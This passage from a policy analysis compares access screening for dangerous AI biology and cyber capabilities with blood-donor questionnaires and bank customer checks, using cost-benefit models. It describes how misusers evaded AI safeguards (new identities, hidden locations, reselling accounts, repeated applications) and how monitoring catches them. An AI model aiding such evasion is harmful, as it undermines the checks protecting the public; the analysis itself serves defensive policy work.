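To guard against insider threats, OpenAI also has applicants attest that they have channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person who watches for such threats. They must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. If an organisation breaks the terms and a third party is harmed as a result, the organisation must cover OpenAI's resulting liabilities, unless it is a government body legally barred from agreeing to this. That gives a company or university a financial reason to supervise its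 staff.

OpenAI reserves its most capable biology models, offered as GPT-Rosalind, for what it calls frontier life sciences research. An organisation has to request access to them separately, even if it already has approval for the mainline models.

Most of the scientists in Anthropic's five cases could probably have met OpenAI's written conditions for the lower level. A virologist at a military institute for infectious diseases has a real employer and a purpose that fits the employer's mission. The rules on insiders protect against a dangerous employee of a responsible organisation, but they do very little if the organisation itself has a harmful aim. To refuse the virologist, OpenAI would have to rely on its regional exclusions or its own opinion of the institute. Its conditions would at least have kept out the resellers, which had no research mission.

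### Institutions that vouch for researchers

Feldman and colleagues would make the institution's role explicit. Their scheme has three layers, which they call tiers, though every user passes through all of them.

In the first layer, a researcher applies to a university, hospital, company or government laboratory instead of to the AI developer. The institution confirms who the researcher is, reviews the proposed use and vouches for both. The developer keeps a list of institutions it trusts to do this. When deciding which to include, it might check whether an institution has a biosafety committee, receives government funding that comes with oversight, and has followed the rules in the past. The developer would demand more of institutions for more dangerous models. An institution may also sponsor an outsider, such as a visiting scholar or an independent researcher, if it takes responsibility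 for that person.

The second layer checks what the model produces. Software compares each design with known pathogens and looks for signs of hazardous functions. If there is a match, the system can freeze the result until a person has compared it with the researcher's declared purpose, rather than refusing the request automatically.

The third layer is monitoring of the researcher's conduct over months. One warning may have a good explanation, but repeated warnings or an unusual pattern of use would prompt a review. An institution that keeps vouching for people who cause trouble, or fails to deal with their misconduct, could lose access for all its staff.

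This last penalty gives institutions a strong reason to vet carefully. It may also tempt them to keep quiet about a problem, since a university that reports one bad researcher risks losing access for hundreds of good ones. Feldman and colleagues leave such details, including appeals and review deadlines, to whoever runs the scheme.

They wrote mainly about specialised tools for designing proteins and other biological molecules, but a company could apply the same layers to the blocked parts of a general model like Claude. The first layer would have seriously hindered the platform in Anthropic's first case. Its operator came back under new identities. That is easy when an account needs only an email address and a payment card, but much harder when a recognised institution has to vouch for each user. The reseller in the third case would have had the same problem.

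The scientists' institutions, however, would probably have vouched for them. Two of the five projects belonged to state research programs, and a third was planned for a military institute. The developer would then have to decide whether to trust the institution. If it distrusted every institution in certain countries, it would in effect be imposing a categorical restriction. Feldman and colleagues concede that a well-resourced state could also set up a front institution, and that their scheme works best against people acting alone.

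The second layer would probably have flagged the virus projects, but a reviewer would have found that the results matched the declared research. This comparison catches people who lie about their project, but it misses dangerous projects that scientists openly declare. The second layer might not have flagged new toxins, because comparison with known pathogens misses unfamiliar designs. The third layer might have drawn attention to the researcher in the fifth case, who told Claude to keep the identity of the biological agents vague in progress reports.

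### NTI's levels of risk

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, published a different scheme in January 2026, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026). Carter and Butchello first interviewed people about six existing examples of managed access, then consulted 15 more people and held a workshop. Their framework covers AI tools trained on biological data.

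Carter and Butchello assess the tool before the user. They place each tool at one of four risk levels according to how much it could help someone misuse biology. A tool that predicts whether two proteins will interact is at the lowest level, while one trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new experiments is at the highest. Tools also move up if they can produce designs unlike anything in nature or work across many kinds of organism.

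The developer then decides how to provide the tool. A user who gets the full model can alter it, remove its safeguards and pass it on, so Carter and Butchello would accept lighter checks if the model stays on the developer's servers.

| Risk level of the tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use it on the developer's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
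| Medium | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| High | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

The checks become stricter as the risk rises. To confirm that a user is identifiable and legitimate, a developer might verify an email address or phone number and look for a link to a relevant institution. To confirm that the user has a reason for access, it would check an official ID or hold a video call, and look at the user's publications or their employer's mission. For a specific project, it would also ask for funding documents or evidence of institutional support, or contact a colleague who knows the plans.

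Suppose a doctoral student wants to use a high-risk tool to study vaccines. If the tool runs on the developer's servers, the developer might accept an ID, a published paper and a plausible reason. If the student wants to download the tool, the developer would also check the project. Most tools would need few checks or none, which is an advantage over blocking the whole subject.

Carter and Butchello worry that the usual signs of legitimacy favour people at wealthy, established institutions. They want flexible criteria, and one of their interviewees wanted a person rather than software to make the decisions. Flexibility helps an honest scientist at a little-known institute, but it also makes a front institution's explanation easier for a screener to accept.

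These checks would have exposed most of the disguises in the five cases if Anthropic had applied them to Claude. The bird flu researcher used a privacy email service with an automatically generated username, and the reseller had a random address, so neither could have shown an institutional address. Carter and Butchello also suggest monitoring how many requests an account sends. Even this simple check would probably have flagged the reseller, which exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a matter of days.

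But an honest application from the same scientists might well have succeeded, because they worked in the relevant field and the checks include no rule about nationality or military employers. The strictest check, on the project itself, would be fairly easy for someone in a national research program to pass, because such a program produces the documents a reviewer wants. It would be harder for a scientist who is still applying for a grant and wants the tool's help to plan the work, whether or not the plan is dangerous.

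### The American rules for listed pathogens

The US government already screens people for access to dangerous pathogens. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, as Feldman and colleagues describe it, the law specifies which pathogens and toxins the government regulates and which people may never have access to them. A laboratory that wants to work with a listed pathogen must register, appoint an official responsible for compliance, and control access to the material. The Justice Department conducts a security risk assessment of individuals, and the laboratory considers the result when deciding who gets access.

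These rules combine categorical restrictions with individual assessment. They bar certain classes of people, even those with a good reason for doing the research. Everyone else goes through an individual government background check and then needs their employer's approval. An AI company can copy the categorical bar by refusing people on public sanctions lists, and it can ask employers to approve their own researchers. It can't easily copy the background check, because officials can search criminal and intelligence records that a company never sees. This may be one reason Anthropic is working with the US government on its program for life scientists.

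The comparison is limited because people can easily copy an AI model's answer, while a laboratory can lock a pathogen in a freezer and count the vials. The law also works from a list, and AI can help design things that aren't on any list, such as the new compounds in Anthropic's last two cases.

The American system would also be hard to extend to the five scientists, who all worked abroad. A thorough background check on them would need help from their own governments, at least two of which were supporting the research. A government running a weapons program has good reason to hide it, so its help would be less reliable than the American government's own checks on American applicants.

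For the most dangerous models, Feldman and colleagues suggest that a federal agency could vet individual researchers, with their institutions still doing the first review. They expect this to be the hardest of their proposals to carry out, because the agency would need money and permanent staff. For now, the companies decide who gets access. Gounder points out that no American law required Anthropic to build the filter that caught the first case or to publish what it found.

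A scientist who passes an AI company's screening may still face a check when ordering DNA, because a design must be made into physical material before it can hurt anyone. US guidance from 2024 tells DNA suppliers to compare orders with databases of worrying sequences and verify their customers. Carter and Butchello say suppliers often want signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer for high-risk orders, which is more than NTI's framework would require for even the most dangerous AI tool. Feldman and colleagues doubt that screening DNA orders is enough by itself, partly because a researcher could have the DNA made abroad.

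## Can questionnaires and identity checks tell who is dangerous?

Blood services and AI companies both have to rely heavily on what applicants tell them about themselves. A questionnaire is valid if it separates dangerous people from harmless ones, which requires that the true answers differ between the two groups and that people give them. The question "Do you plan to rob a bank?" would separate thieves from penetration testers if the thieves answered honestly. Almost everyone would answer "How tall are you?" honestly, but their answers wouldn't help distinguish the two groups.

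### Which answers go with infection

Flannagan, Davison and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of eight possible signs of infection risk to help Britain choose its new donor questions (*Determining the strength of evidence for an association between sexual indicators*, 2024). They gave each study one to three points for its size and number of locations, then gave each sign the total points of the studies that had linked it to HIV or another sexually transmitted infection.

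| Possible sign of risk | Points | Studies with the full three points |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier bacterial infection, such as syphilis | 49 | 9 |
| Chemsex | 46 | 7 |
| Number of recent partners | 33 | 5 |
| Condom use | 28 | 5 |
| Type of sex | 25 | 4 |
| Attending a sexual health clinic | 3 | 1 |
| New partner | 3 | 0 |
| Exclusive relationship | 0 | 0 |

A high score means that many large studies found a link, not that the link is strong. Some links were strong, though. In one study, men with syphilis acquired HIV at a rate of 7.2 per 100 men per year, compared with 2.0 for other men. In another, the odds of acquiring HIV were 2.4 times as high for men with more than ten partners in six months as for men with fewer than five.

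Very little evidence supports the question about new partners, although the British and American questionnaires both depend on it. This may only be because few researchers had studied it. Flannagan and colleagues still recommended considering it, and Britain also took into account what donors could remember and were willing to answer. A bigger gap in the evidence is that 46 of the 58 studies covered only men who have sex with men (MSM), while blood services now ask everybody the questions.

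The FDA paid for a more direct test, the ADVANCE study, described in *HIV risk behavior profiles among men who have sex with men* (Custer, Whitaker and colleagues, 2023). Between December 2020 and November 2022, blood centres recruited men in eight American metropolitan areas who were 18 to 39 years old, had had sex with another man in the past three months and were interested in donating. The study excluded anyone who said he had HIV, had injected drugs or exchanged sex for money or drugs in the past three months, or had recently had certain other sexually transmitted infections.

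In all, 1,566 men answered questions on a tablet computer and gave a blood sample. The questions covered the past one, three and twelve months and asked about number of partners, kinds of sex, partners' HIV status and use of PrEP, the medication that prevents HIV. Laboratories tested the blood for HIV and for tenofovir, one of the drugs in PrEP pills. If a man had HIV, another test estimated whether he had caught it recently, because donation tests can miss recent infections.

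Four men had HIV, but none had been infected recently, so ADVANCE could not show which answers go with recent infection, which is what a blood service most needs to know. One of the four later admitted that he had already known about his infection, although he had been asked about this when the study began.

Custer and colleagues compared men who said they took PrEP with men who said they did not. In the past three months, 62.4 percent of the men not on PrEP had only one partner, compared with 13.5 percent of those on it. In a second questionnaire, 33.3 percent of the men not on PrEP and 78.4 percent of those on it reported a new male partner.

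So the questions distinguish between men with different sex lives. But this comparison only checks some answers against others, and PrEP use is an odd stand-in for danger because men with many partners have more reason to take the drug, which then protects them from HIV.

About a quarter of the participants, 313 of 1,278, would have passed the FDA's new questions. This helps estimate how many men the new rule might admit, but it doesn't show that they are safer than the men it excludes. Custer and colleagues acknowledge that the study lacked the statistical power to compare individual assessment with the old deferral.

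### Donors who broke the rules

Honesty is easier to study, because researchers can promise donors anonymity and ask them again. *Noncompliance with blood donor selection criteria* (Sauvage, Spinardi et al., 2019) surveyed 108,386 donors in France online and estimated that 5.6 percent had given blood even though a rule excluded them. *Undisclosed Sexual Risk Exposures* (Preußel, Albrecht and Offergeld, 2022) surveyed 14,882 donors in Germany, looked only at sexual risks, and found that 3.0 percent had broken a rule.

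The true figures could be higher, because donors who have lied to a blood service may well prefer not to discuss it, even anonymously. Only 26 percent of invited donors answered in France, and possibly as few as 4.2 percent in Germany.

At the time of the French survey, France had a group rule, which deferred men who had had sex with a man in the past year, and an individual rule, which deferred anyone who had had more than one partner in the past four months. Of the male donors, 0.73 percent had broken the group rule, while 1.9 percent of all donors had broken the individual rule. We can't tell from these rates which rule people obey more faithfully, because the individual rule covers far more people and a survey of donors misses everyone who obeyed either rule by not donating.

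Donors can also break a rule without lying. Some French donors said they had mentioned the problem in their interview and staff had let them donate anyway. This was more common when the rule had nothing to do with sex. Deliberate lies seem to be rarer. In *Completing the donor history questionnaire*, a survey of 5,556 donors, 68 (1.2 percent) admitted intentionally giving a false answer.

People who answer screening questions untruthfully mostly give innocent reasons. *Perceptions of donor screening* (O'Brien, Osmond and Goldman, 2025) reports interviews with 798 first-time Canadian donors whose blood had tested positive for an infection and 3,192 similar donors whose blood had not. Nearly all said they had answered truthfully. Yet 21 percent of the infected donors and 16 percent of the others agreed that it is fine not to answer truthfully if you know your blood is safe. Of those who agreed,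 94 percent still believed they had been truthful.

O'Brien and colleagues think donors judge the risk themselves and then decide whether they need to disclose it. A man who injected drugs once, twenty years ago, may take the question to be about whether his blood is safe, and so deny having injected. But donors can be wrong about their blood, as many of the infected ones presumably were.

Some blood donors hide an HIV diagnosis. In the Brazilian state of Amazonas, undisclosed cases made up almost 10 percent of donors' long-term HIV infections, according to *HIV acute infection and long-term undisclosed HIV status among blood donors*. The paper speculates that some of these donors were using the blood bank to confirm their diagnosis.

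### HIV drugs in donated blood

Laboratories can check some donors' answers because HIV drugs leave traces in the blood. Custer, Quiner and colleagues (2020), in *HIV antiretroviral therapy and prevention use in US blood donors*, found treatment drugs in 46 of 299 HIV-positive donations and in none of 300 uninfected ones. People being treated for HIV normally know they have it, so most of these 46 donors had probably concealed it. The researchers also found PrEP drugs, which are taken to prevent HIV, in 9 of 1,494 samples from uninfected, first-time male donors.

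Debrah, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Pre‐exposure prophylaxis use in blood donors in England*, looked for undeclared PrEP where it was most likely, among male donors whose blood showed signs of current or past syphilis. They found PrEP drugs in 6 of 84 such samples from 2023. They found none in 150 samples from first-time donors without syphilis, though a group that small could easily miss a rate of one in 200.

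These tests undercount the donors who should have been excluded, because they detect only about the last five days of use, while the rule excludes anyone who has taken a pill in the past three months. They also can't distinguish PrEP from the drugs people take after a possible exposure or to treat HIV, but any of the three should have kept the donor from giving blood.

Of the 20 donors that English researchers have identified this way since 2018, several had also failed to mention that they had once had syphilis, and one had had many new male partners. But one of the others had been with the same partner for 18 months, and another for two years. Only the drug made those two ineligible. They may have decided for themselves that they were safe, as O'Brien and colleagues describe.

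### Wording, privacy and fairness

Some false answers come from vague questions. At some German blood centres, donors are asked whether they have had more than three sexual partners in the past year, while other centres ask about "frequently changing" partners. A donor who has had four partners in a year can honestly think that this is not frequent. Preußel and colleagues found that 2.0 percent of donors at the centres with the vaguer question had donated despite having had more than three partners, compared with 1.3 percent at the other centres.

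Embarrassment can also discourage people from answering. Of the 80 men in the German survey who had broken the rule on sex between men, 35 thought that questions about sexual risk were too personal. Even though the survey was anonymous, 21 percent of all the donors refused to answer at least one such question.

Asking the questions by computer helps a little, if at all. Canada replaced face-to-face questions about sex and drugs with an electronic form in 2016, but donors' sense of privacy did not change. About nine in ten were already satisfied, so there was little room for improvement. But *Development and Pilot Assessment of an AI-Generated Digital Donor Eligibility Screening Tool* cites a randomised trial in which a computerised questionnaire found risks that the paper form had missed in 0.1 to 2.7 percent of donors.

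It may help more to let people see the questions before they travel. In the survey that found 68 deliberate liars, 8 percent of donors had postponed a donation after reading the questionnaire at home. Of those who had lied at the donation site, 42 percent said an important reason for lying was that they didn't want to be turned away after arriving.

Many people expected donors to be more honest under a rule they considered fair. Earlier research that Preußel and colleagues cite had linked dishonesty among men who have sex with men to their rejection of rules based on sexual orientation. If resentment was a major cause, false answers should have become less common after Britain dropped its group rule in June 2021.

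The English drug tests show no clear improvement. In *Undeclared pre-exposure or post-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP/PEP) use*, Maddox, Reynolds and colleagues (2023) found PrEP drugs in 4 of 57 men with syphilis in the first half of 2021 and 3 of 57 in the second half. Over a longer period, Debrah and colleagues found a rate of 5.9 percent before the change and 7.1 percent after it, with ten cases in each period. Among men known to have had male partners, the rate fell from 7 of 58 to 4 of 75, but chance could explain a difference that small.

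This is a weak test of the fairness theory because Britain kept its deferral for PrEP, so a man who resents that deferral has as much reason to hide his medication as before. Still, O'Brien and colleagues also describe Canadian donors' compliance with the new questions on sexual behaviour as "sub-optimal". One likely reason is that individual questions give more people a motive to lie. Under the old rule, only men who had had sex with men had that motive, but anyone who has recently started dating may be tempted to lie about new partners.

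### What an AI application can show

Suppose two women apply for access to an AI model that can write exploits. Both have genuine passports and the same certificate in offensive security, work at the same testing firm, and sign a promise to follow the rules. One of them intends to sell what she learns about clients' networks.

The passport shows who each woman is, the certificate shows that she has the skill, and the signature shows that she was willing to sign. Both women meet all three requirements, so a reviewer cannot tell them apart even if every answer on the form is true. The only question that could distinguish them is what they plan to do with the model, and the dishonest one will lie about that.

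A truthful answer to a donor question helps the blood service judge the danger, because the question is about conduct that can itself cause an infection. A certificate is less useful for this purpose, because holding one doesn't cause anyone to commit a crime or prevent it. If anything, it is a sign that a dishonest applicant could do more damage, though such a person may also need the model's help less.

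Evidence of past work is somewhat better, because it takes time and money to fake. A year-old firm with real clients is unlikely to be a teenager's prank. But such evidence mostly separates people with resources from people without them. A criminal gang that can wait a year, or an intelligence service with a front company, may look more respectable than an honest freelancer.

The documents also describe only the applicant on the day of the application. They can remain accurate even if someone later steals the account, or if its owner lends it to a colleague or quietly resells access to strangers. An insider like the dishonest tester is even harder to catch, because the right person is using the account for work that looks normal. A clean record doesn't prove much either. Three of the ten men that Maddox and colleagues found with HIV drugs in their blood were repeat donors, who may also have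 concealed risks at earlier donations.

A company could try to learn from experience which applicants are dangerous, but it would face the same problem as ADVANCE. If one approved user in 1,000 were dangerous, a company that followed 1,566 approved users and detected every misuse would find only one or two cases, far too few to show whether certificates or client references predict misuse.

It could instead count how often its filters flag each user, which would provide much more data. But this count could mislead in the same way as PrEP use in ADVANCE. An honest penetration tester who writes exploits all day will trigger many flags, while a careful thief may trigger very few. Paying people to apply under false pretences and counting how many get through would be more informative. That would measure how well reviewers detect invented credentials, though not how well they detect a bad motive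 behind real ones.

The donor surveys are a poor guide to how malicious applicants behave, because hardly any of those donors wanted to hurt a patient. They are more useful for predicting how harmless applicants behave. If many harmless people think a requirement is pointless, some of them will exaggerate their experience or borrow a colleague's account, so a lie is weaker evidence that an applicant is dangerous. The virologists who hid their location to use Claude may be an example of harmless people evading a requirement.

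### What banks and DNA suppliers know about their customers

Know-your-customer checks began in banking, so it would help to know how well they work there. Feldman and colleagues point out that banks verify every customer and monitor transactions, yet modern payment systems still process enormous volumes every day. This is good evidence that honest customers can tolerate the checks, but it does not show how many money launderers get past them.

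That number is hard to find, because unnoticed laundering does not appear in any record. Money laundering continues in countries where every bank checks its customers, so the checks miss some of it. False alarms are hard to count too, since a bank that reports a suspicious payment may never learn whether its suspicion was correct. As Feldman and colleagues explain, the banking rules allow for the fact that perfect automated detection is impossible. A warning is meant to start a review, after which a payment with a legitimate purpose can go ahead.

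Banks can also see more of the crime than AI companies can. Governments give banks lists of people they must refuse, and the laundered money moves through accounts the banks monitor. When someone misuses an exploit, the break-in happens on another company's network, where the AI company can't see it.

Suppliers of made-to-order DNA have a customer's delivery address and perhaps a biosafety officer to call. Someone who orders a sequence from a dangerous pathogen is most likely a scientist who studies it, so treating every such order as a sign of bad intent would produce mostly false alarms. Checking the customer can clear these scientists, but it can also clear a dishonest scientist at a real institution, and the supplier may never find out what that person did with the DNA.

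Banks and DNA suppliers can't reliably count the dangerous customers they have served, so an AI company can't use their data to estimate what share of dangerous customers screening catches.

### Deterrence and traceability

Identity checks could be worth having even if they never caught a dangerous applicant. They may deter dangerous people from applying, make misuse harder and help investigators find who was responsible afterwards.

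The blood evidence gives some support to the first of these. The donors who postponed a visit after reading the questions at home screened themselves out, so they would not appear in any count of refusals. In ADVANCE, about 1 percent of the men who came forward had HIV, well below the rate among American MSM. Custer and colleagues suggest that men who knew they had HIV may have stayed away because they knew they could not donate.

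But these people didn't want to harm anyone, and concern for the victim won't keep a thief away. Fear of punishment might, but the donor surveys are little evidence of that. In Canada, for example, donors face no legal penalty for failing to admit a risk.

The argument that checks make access harder to get is stronger. A thief who needs a real identity, an employer and a history of legitimate work has to put in much more money and effort than one who needs only an email address. The operator of the research platform that Anthropic banned was back within days, which shows how easy it is to return when nobody checks, but not that a stricter check would stop a determined group. A check also can't make the thief's task harder than using the best alternative, which may be a stolen account or an open-weight model.

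Traceability is the clearest practical benefit of identity checks. They let a company exclude a person, not just close an account, and warn other companies. Feldman and colleagues cite banking experience that checks, monitoring and reports of suspicious activity make illicit money easier to detect and trace. This experience is reasonable support for the idea, but their scheme for biology is a proposal with no track record.

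Tracing also requires someone to connect the harm to the account. The victim of a hack may recover the intruder's code without learning which AI model helped write it, or whether any did. If investigators find the account but its login was stolen, they will suspect the wrong person at first. If the culprit works for a foreign intelligence service, investigators may identify the culprit but be unable to make an arrest.

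## How much risk remains under each approach?

AI companies don't publish estimates of how often malicious users get past all their checks, as blood services do for infectious blood, so anyone comparing access policies has to invent some of the numbers. The comparison is still useful because it shows how harmful misuse would have to be for one policy to do better than another.

### How blood services calculate the risk

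Nearly all the remaining HIV risk comes from donations made during the window period. To estimate this risk, a service multiplies the rate of new infections among its donors by the length of the window period. *Residual risk of HIV, HBV, and HCV transmission through blood transfusion*, a study from Benin, credits the method to Schreiber and colleagues and gives this formula, with the window period in days:

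residual risk = incidence × window period / 365

Incidence is the number of new infections per person-year (one donor followed for one year). Services measure it among repeat donors by counting those who test positive after an earlier negative test, then dividing by the total time that all repeat donors spent between donations.

Suppose that 2 in every 100,000 donors catch HIV each year and the test misses an infection for the first 9 days. The risk per donation is 2/100,000 × 9/365, or about 1 in 2 million. The Benin study uses a 22-day window for HIV because it assumes no nucleic acid testing. With that window, the risk from the same donors would be about 1 in 830,000 per donation.

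Screening donors lowers the incidence, and better tests shorten the window. The remaining risk is the product of the two, so a short window also shrinks the difference in risk between a good donor rule and a mediocre one.

The formula works only if the timing of a donation is unrelated to the timing of an infection. Someone who fears a recent exposure and gives blood to get a free HIV test is especially likely to be in the window period. Some people worried that looser rules would attract more of these donors, but AABB's *TTIMS Data Confirm No Increased Risk of Transfusion-Transmission of HIV* (2025) reports that this does not seem to have happened in the United States. Since the rules loosened, first-time donors with HIV have on average been infected for longer when they donate, whereas more test-seeking would have shortened that time.

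### Current estimates for HIV

JPAC's *Estimated residual risk for HBV, HCV and HIV* (2025) reports that 9 British repeat donors caught HIV during 2.3 million person-years between 2022 and 2024, an incidence of 0.39 per 100,000 person-years. If newly infected donors are infectious but test negative for 9 days, about 0.10 donations per million would be infectious and undetected. The United Kingdom collects about 1.7 million donations a year, so testing would miss an infectious donation roughly once every six years, though not every such donation would infect a patient.

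*Surveillance Report* (O'Brien, 2025) gives the Canadian estimate, and *Current advances in 2025* (Saifee, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) summarises monitoring of about 60 percent of the American blood supply from 2017 to 2023.

| Country | Donor rule at the time | Missed HIV donations per million | One in |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 2022–2024 | Individual questions | 0.10 | 10 million |
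| Canada, 2022–2024 | Individual questions from September 2022 | 0.08 | 13 million |
| United States, earlier period | 12-month deferral for MSM | 0.45 | 2.2 million |
| United States, later period | 3-month deferral for MSM | 0.23 | 4.3 million |

The British figure is twice the estimate for 2021–2023, but it reflects very few people. Six repeat donors caught HIV in 2024, compared with a typical two or three. In interviews they mostly described lower-risk sexual behaviour that would not have excluded them under the individual questions. The uncertainty ranges for the two estimates also overlap.

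Canada's estimated risk is higher than the 1 in 20.7 million that Canadian Blood Services predicted before it changed the rule. Here too the numbers are tiny, with at most four HIV-positive donations found a year over the past five years. O'Brien reports that the rate of positive donations is similar to before the change, and investigations found no patient who had caught an infection from a transfusion.

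In the United States, the risk fell by about half after the deferral became shorter. This drop is not evidence that the shorter deferral reduced the risk, because new infections among donors may have fallen for other reasons. The data also end in 2023, so they provide little information about the individual questions the FDA introduced that year.

Where blood is collected can affect the remaining risk much more than which of these rules the service uses. *Risk factors associated with HIV infection in four large Brazilian blood centers* puts the HIV risk per million transfused units at 5.46 in Brazil, compared with 0.52 in Germany and 0.40 in France.

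Mosselmans, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of donor exclusion criteria on blood safety and volume of donations*, reviewed 14 studies that modelled looser blood donation rules for men who have sex with men. One study found that ending a three-month deferral would raise the HIV risk by 300 percent, or only 0.04 more infected units per million donations. Mosselmans and colleagues note that a cautious blood bank might find the 300 percent increase intolerable, while society as a whole might accept 0.04 more infected units per million.

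Abandoning donor screening altogether would increase the risk more. In one model, dropping every American deferral based on risk, including those for injecting drugs and selling sex, added 49 HIV-positive units a year. Mosselmans and colleagues rate the certainty of that estimate as very low. Six of the older models predicted more infected donors than blood services later found, so models of this kind may overestimate the risk of loosening a rule.

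### Open access, screening and a total block

The same kind of comparison is possible for AI, but only with made-up inputs. Suppose that 100,000 people apply to use a dangerous AI capability and 10 of them are malicious. Access gives each legitimate user a benefit b and lets each malicious user cause an average harm H. Suppose also that the company's screening stops 9 of the 10 malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5 percent of the legitimate ones, or about 5,000 people.

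Compared with open access, the screen prevents 9H of harm and loses about 5,000b of benefit, so it is the better policy if H is greater than about 556b. Compared with a total block, it preserves about 95,000b of benefit but lets in one malicious user, so it is better as long as H is below about 95,000b.

If b is $1,000, screening is the best of the three policies when the average malicious user would do between $556,000 and $95 million of damage. The company should let everyone in if the damage would be less than that, and no one if it would be more.

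A company that can't screen users must choose between open access and a block, and the block is better once H exceeds about 10,000b, or $10 million. So a good screen lets a company offer a capability nearly ten times as dangerous as the most dangerous one it could offer to everyone.

H is the average harm per malicious user, and most of these users may do none. If nine of the ten would fail and the tenth would do $50 million of damage, H is $5 million. Halving the number of malicious applicants and doubling H leaves the decision unchanged.

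### A weak screen and a group ban

Expecting a screen to stop nine in ten malicious applicants may be unrealistic, because documents are weak evidence of a person's intentions. Suppliers of made-to-order DNA have had the same difficulty. Edward You represented the FBI when the US government wrote its 2010 guidance for these suppliers. He recalls in Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) that the participants developed lists of worrying sequences but did much less to understand customers' intent.

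Suppose the screen stops only 3 of the 10 malicious applicants and still refuses 5 percent of the legitimate ones. The company could instead ban a group that contains half of the malicious applicants and 20 percent of the legitimate ones. The last column below assumes that H is 10,000b.

| Policy | Legitimate users admitted | Malicious users admitted | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | 99,990 | 10 | −10b |
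| Screen that stops 9 of 10 | about 95,000 | 1 | about 85,000b |
| Screen that stops 3 of 10 | about 95,000 | 7 | about 25,000b |
| Group ban | about 80,000 | 5 | about 30,000b |
| Total block | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the company has only the weak screen, the group ban does best. It stops two more malicious people than the screen does, which prevents 20,000b of harm, but it loses about 15,000b more in benefits. The ban does better, even though the company learns nothing about any individual, because malicious people are much more common inside the group than outside it and the screen is poor. If the company has the good screen, the ban would be much worse than screening, since it would shut out 15,000 more legitimate users and admit four more malicious ones.

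The ban's advantage also depends on H. If H is below about 7,500b, the weak screen is better because the two additional attackers would do too little damage to justify refusing so many people. If H is above about 16,000b, a total block is better than either.

The company could also ban the group and screen everyone else. If the weak screen worked equally well on the remaining applicants, this would admit about 76,000 legitimate users and an average of 3.5 malicious ones, for a result of about 41,000b. That is better than either method alone, though it refuses more legitimate users.

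All of this assumes that members of the group can't hide their membership. If one of the five excluded attackers gets in through a foreign subsidiary or a borrowed account, the ban's result falls to about 20,000b and the weak screen is better again. Chinese companies' continued use of Claude suggests that one in five is not pessimistic.

The company would also need to know what share of malicious applicants belongs to the group, because that determines whether a ban excludes half of them or a twentieth. The FDA at least had data on how much more common HIV was among MSM. An AI company would need similar data for a nationality or a type of customer.

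### When the harm could be enormous

An infected unit of blood can ruin a patient's life, but it reaches very few people, so a blood service can reasonably discuss whether 0.04 more infected units per million is acceptable. A malicious user who got help to start a pandemic could kill millions of people. A policy that works well on average might still be unacceptable if it occasionally led to that.

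In the invented example, suppose access gives each malicious user a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. H is $10 million, and if b is $1,000, the good screen is clearly the best policy. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 instead, H is $1 billion, and the company should block everyone, because even the good screen lets one malicious person through. The decision is hard because the right policy depends on which of these chances is closer to the truth, and we have no long record of AI-assisted pandemics from which to estimate the probability.

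Existing experiments give only a rough idea of the remaining risk. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which AI models gave novices no statistically significant help with hands-on laboratory tasks, at least as of mid-2025. Another study found that AI helped substantially with biology done on a computer. Both results offer some reassurance about novices without laboratory skills, but today's models are much stronger than those of mid-2025.

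NTI also quotes Anthropic, which described the catastrophic biological risk from Mythos Preview with its safeguards in place as "very low but not negligible". Health Canada could compare two numerical estimates of the HIV risk and decide that the difference was acceptable, but nobody can make that comparison with a description like "very low". Several experts told NTI that the field has focused on measuring what models can do without first settling how much risk is tolerable, so the measurements don't lead to decisions.

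The damage from cybercrime usually grows with the amount of misuse. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, an essay from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 2, suggests that a company trying to keep cybercrime damage below $100 million might be able to tolerate up to 100,000 malicious queries. For biological weapons, a few hundred could be too many. Software companies can release a fix after an attack, but NTI calls biological vulnerabilities "drastically harder to patch". Screening that is adequate for cyber exploits could therefore be far too weak for pathogens.

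The essay's estimate for cybercrime assumed that AI would mainly make ordinary hacking cheaper, which is now less likely to hold. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that two OpenAI models beat the hardest simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had built. An attacker with such a model might do much more damage per query.

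### Attackers who respond to the rules

A screen that stops 90 percent of malicious AI users in its first month may stop far fewer a year later, because these users have a strong incentive to study the rule and look for a way around it. American blood donors with HIV, by contrast, did not start timing their donations differently when the rules changed.

Repeated applications alone could let many more malicious applicants through. If a screen has a 90 percent chance of stopping a malicious applicant each time, and the applicant can try five times with a new story, the chance of stopping all five attempts is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. About four of the ten malicious applicants in the example would get in, instead of one. This calculation treats every attempt as independent, but a company that reliably identifies applicants can recognise someone it has already refused.

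Attackers can also gain access without applying, and better questions for applicants would not stop them. NTI cites reports that unauthorised people were using Mythos Preview within days of its announcement, although Anthropic had offered it only to organisations it had chosen.

A ban on a group is especially easy to plan around because everyone knows the rule in advance. If a company bans customers from one country, an intelligence service there can recruit someone elsewhere. Honest researchers in that country are less likely to look for a way around the ban, so over time it may stop fewer malicious people while still refusing just as many legitimate ones.

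### Checks after approval

A blood service doesn't need to trust its questionnaire much, because a laboratory tests the donation afterwards. AI companies also have later checks, mainly classifiers and monitoring of users' conversations. If these checks prevented 80 percent of the harm malicious users would otherwise do, H would be a fifth as large, and each policy could handle a capability five times as dangerous.

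Monitoring can work well even if it misses most dangerous queries. The essay on catastrophic misuse describes a hypothetical attacker who needs 100 answers to make a biological weapon, and monitors that have only a 5 percent chance of catching each dangerous query. The chance of catching the attacker before the last answer is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 percent. The company then bans the attacker and informs the FBI. The essay also proposes requiring a passport or similar proof of identity for access to the biology model.

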